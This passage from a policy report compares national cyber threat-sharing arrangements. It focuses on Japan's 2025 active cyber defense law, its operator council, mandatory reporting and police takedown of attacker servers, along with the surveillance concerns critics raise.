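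The agency's best published figure is the attendance at its 2025 national exercise, in which nearly 500 people from the agency, the armed forces and operators in 11 sectors took part. That is about three times as many as in the two American exercises on AI incidents combined, but the comparison is rough because Singapore's exercise covered cyberattacks in general. Attendance also doesn't measure what the participants got wrong. A more useful figure for the classified briefings would be the number of operators that found an intruder after receiving one, which the agency could publish without naming anyone.

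### Japan's council and its active defense law

Japan has gone furthest in combining information sharing with action against attackers. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists the four parts of Japan's active cyber defense law, enacted on May 16, 2025: cooperation between government and companies, government use of communications data, access to attackers' servers to neutralize threats, and new government bodies to run these activities. The law takes effect in stages by 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025).

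The cooperation takes place in a new council of government and operators, meant to make sharing threat information routine. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, the council may also include security companies and academics. Its designers wanted it to focus on current threats and incidents instead of long policy discussions. Members must meet strict security standards, some of their staff need security clearances, and anyone who leaks information the council shares can face criminal penalties.

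Such a penalty protects information far better than a Traffic Light Protocol label, so the government can tell members more. But an engineer who is unsure whether a contractor may see a warning has a strong reason not to pass it on.

Japan requires operators to share some information. According to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*, the law requires private-sector reports, which should give the government a fuller picture of attacks across the country, and the government can promptly ask operators to deal with newly discovered flaws. Japan also has an older partnership for infrastructure operators, J-CSIP, which is run by a government-backed technology agency (Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Operators can use it to share minor observations that they don't have to report.

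The government set October 1, 2026 as the start of active defense operations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). When there are signs of a serious attack, the police and the armed forces may enter the attacker's server and delete the harmful programs on it. This gives a company a better reason to report than the silent utility had in the earlier example, because the company benefits if its report leads the police to the server attacking it.

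AI may weaken that advantage. An attacker whose tools can automatically rent and set up a new server loses little when the police disable the old one. The police would have to work nearly as fast, or disable something the attacker cannot easily replace.

Critics object mainly to the monitoring that helps the government find such servers. Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, but the law lets the government monitor communications data even in peacetime, including domestic traffic. Supporters point out that the law limits the government to technical data, such as addresses and commands, and that an independent commission has to approve the work. The concern is still reasonable because, as with the US 2015 Act, the people affected will rarely find out.

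Operations began in the same weeks that Japan's privacy regulator recorded its surge of breach reports. Two months is too short to judge whether the law has reduced attacks. The council could start by measuring something simpler, the time between an operator's report and the first warning to other members.
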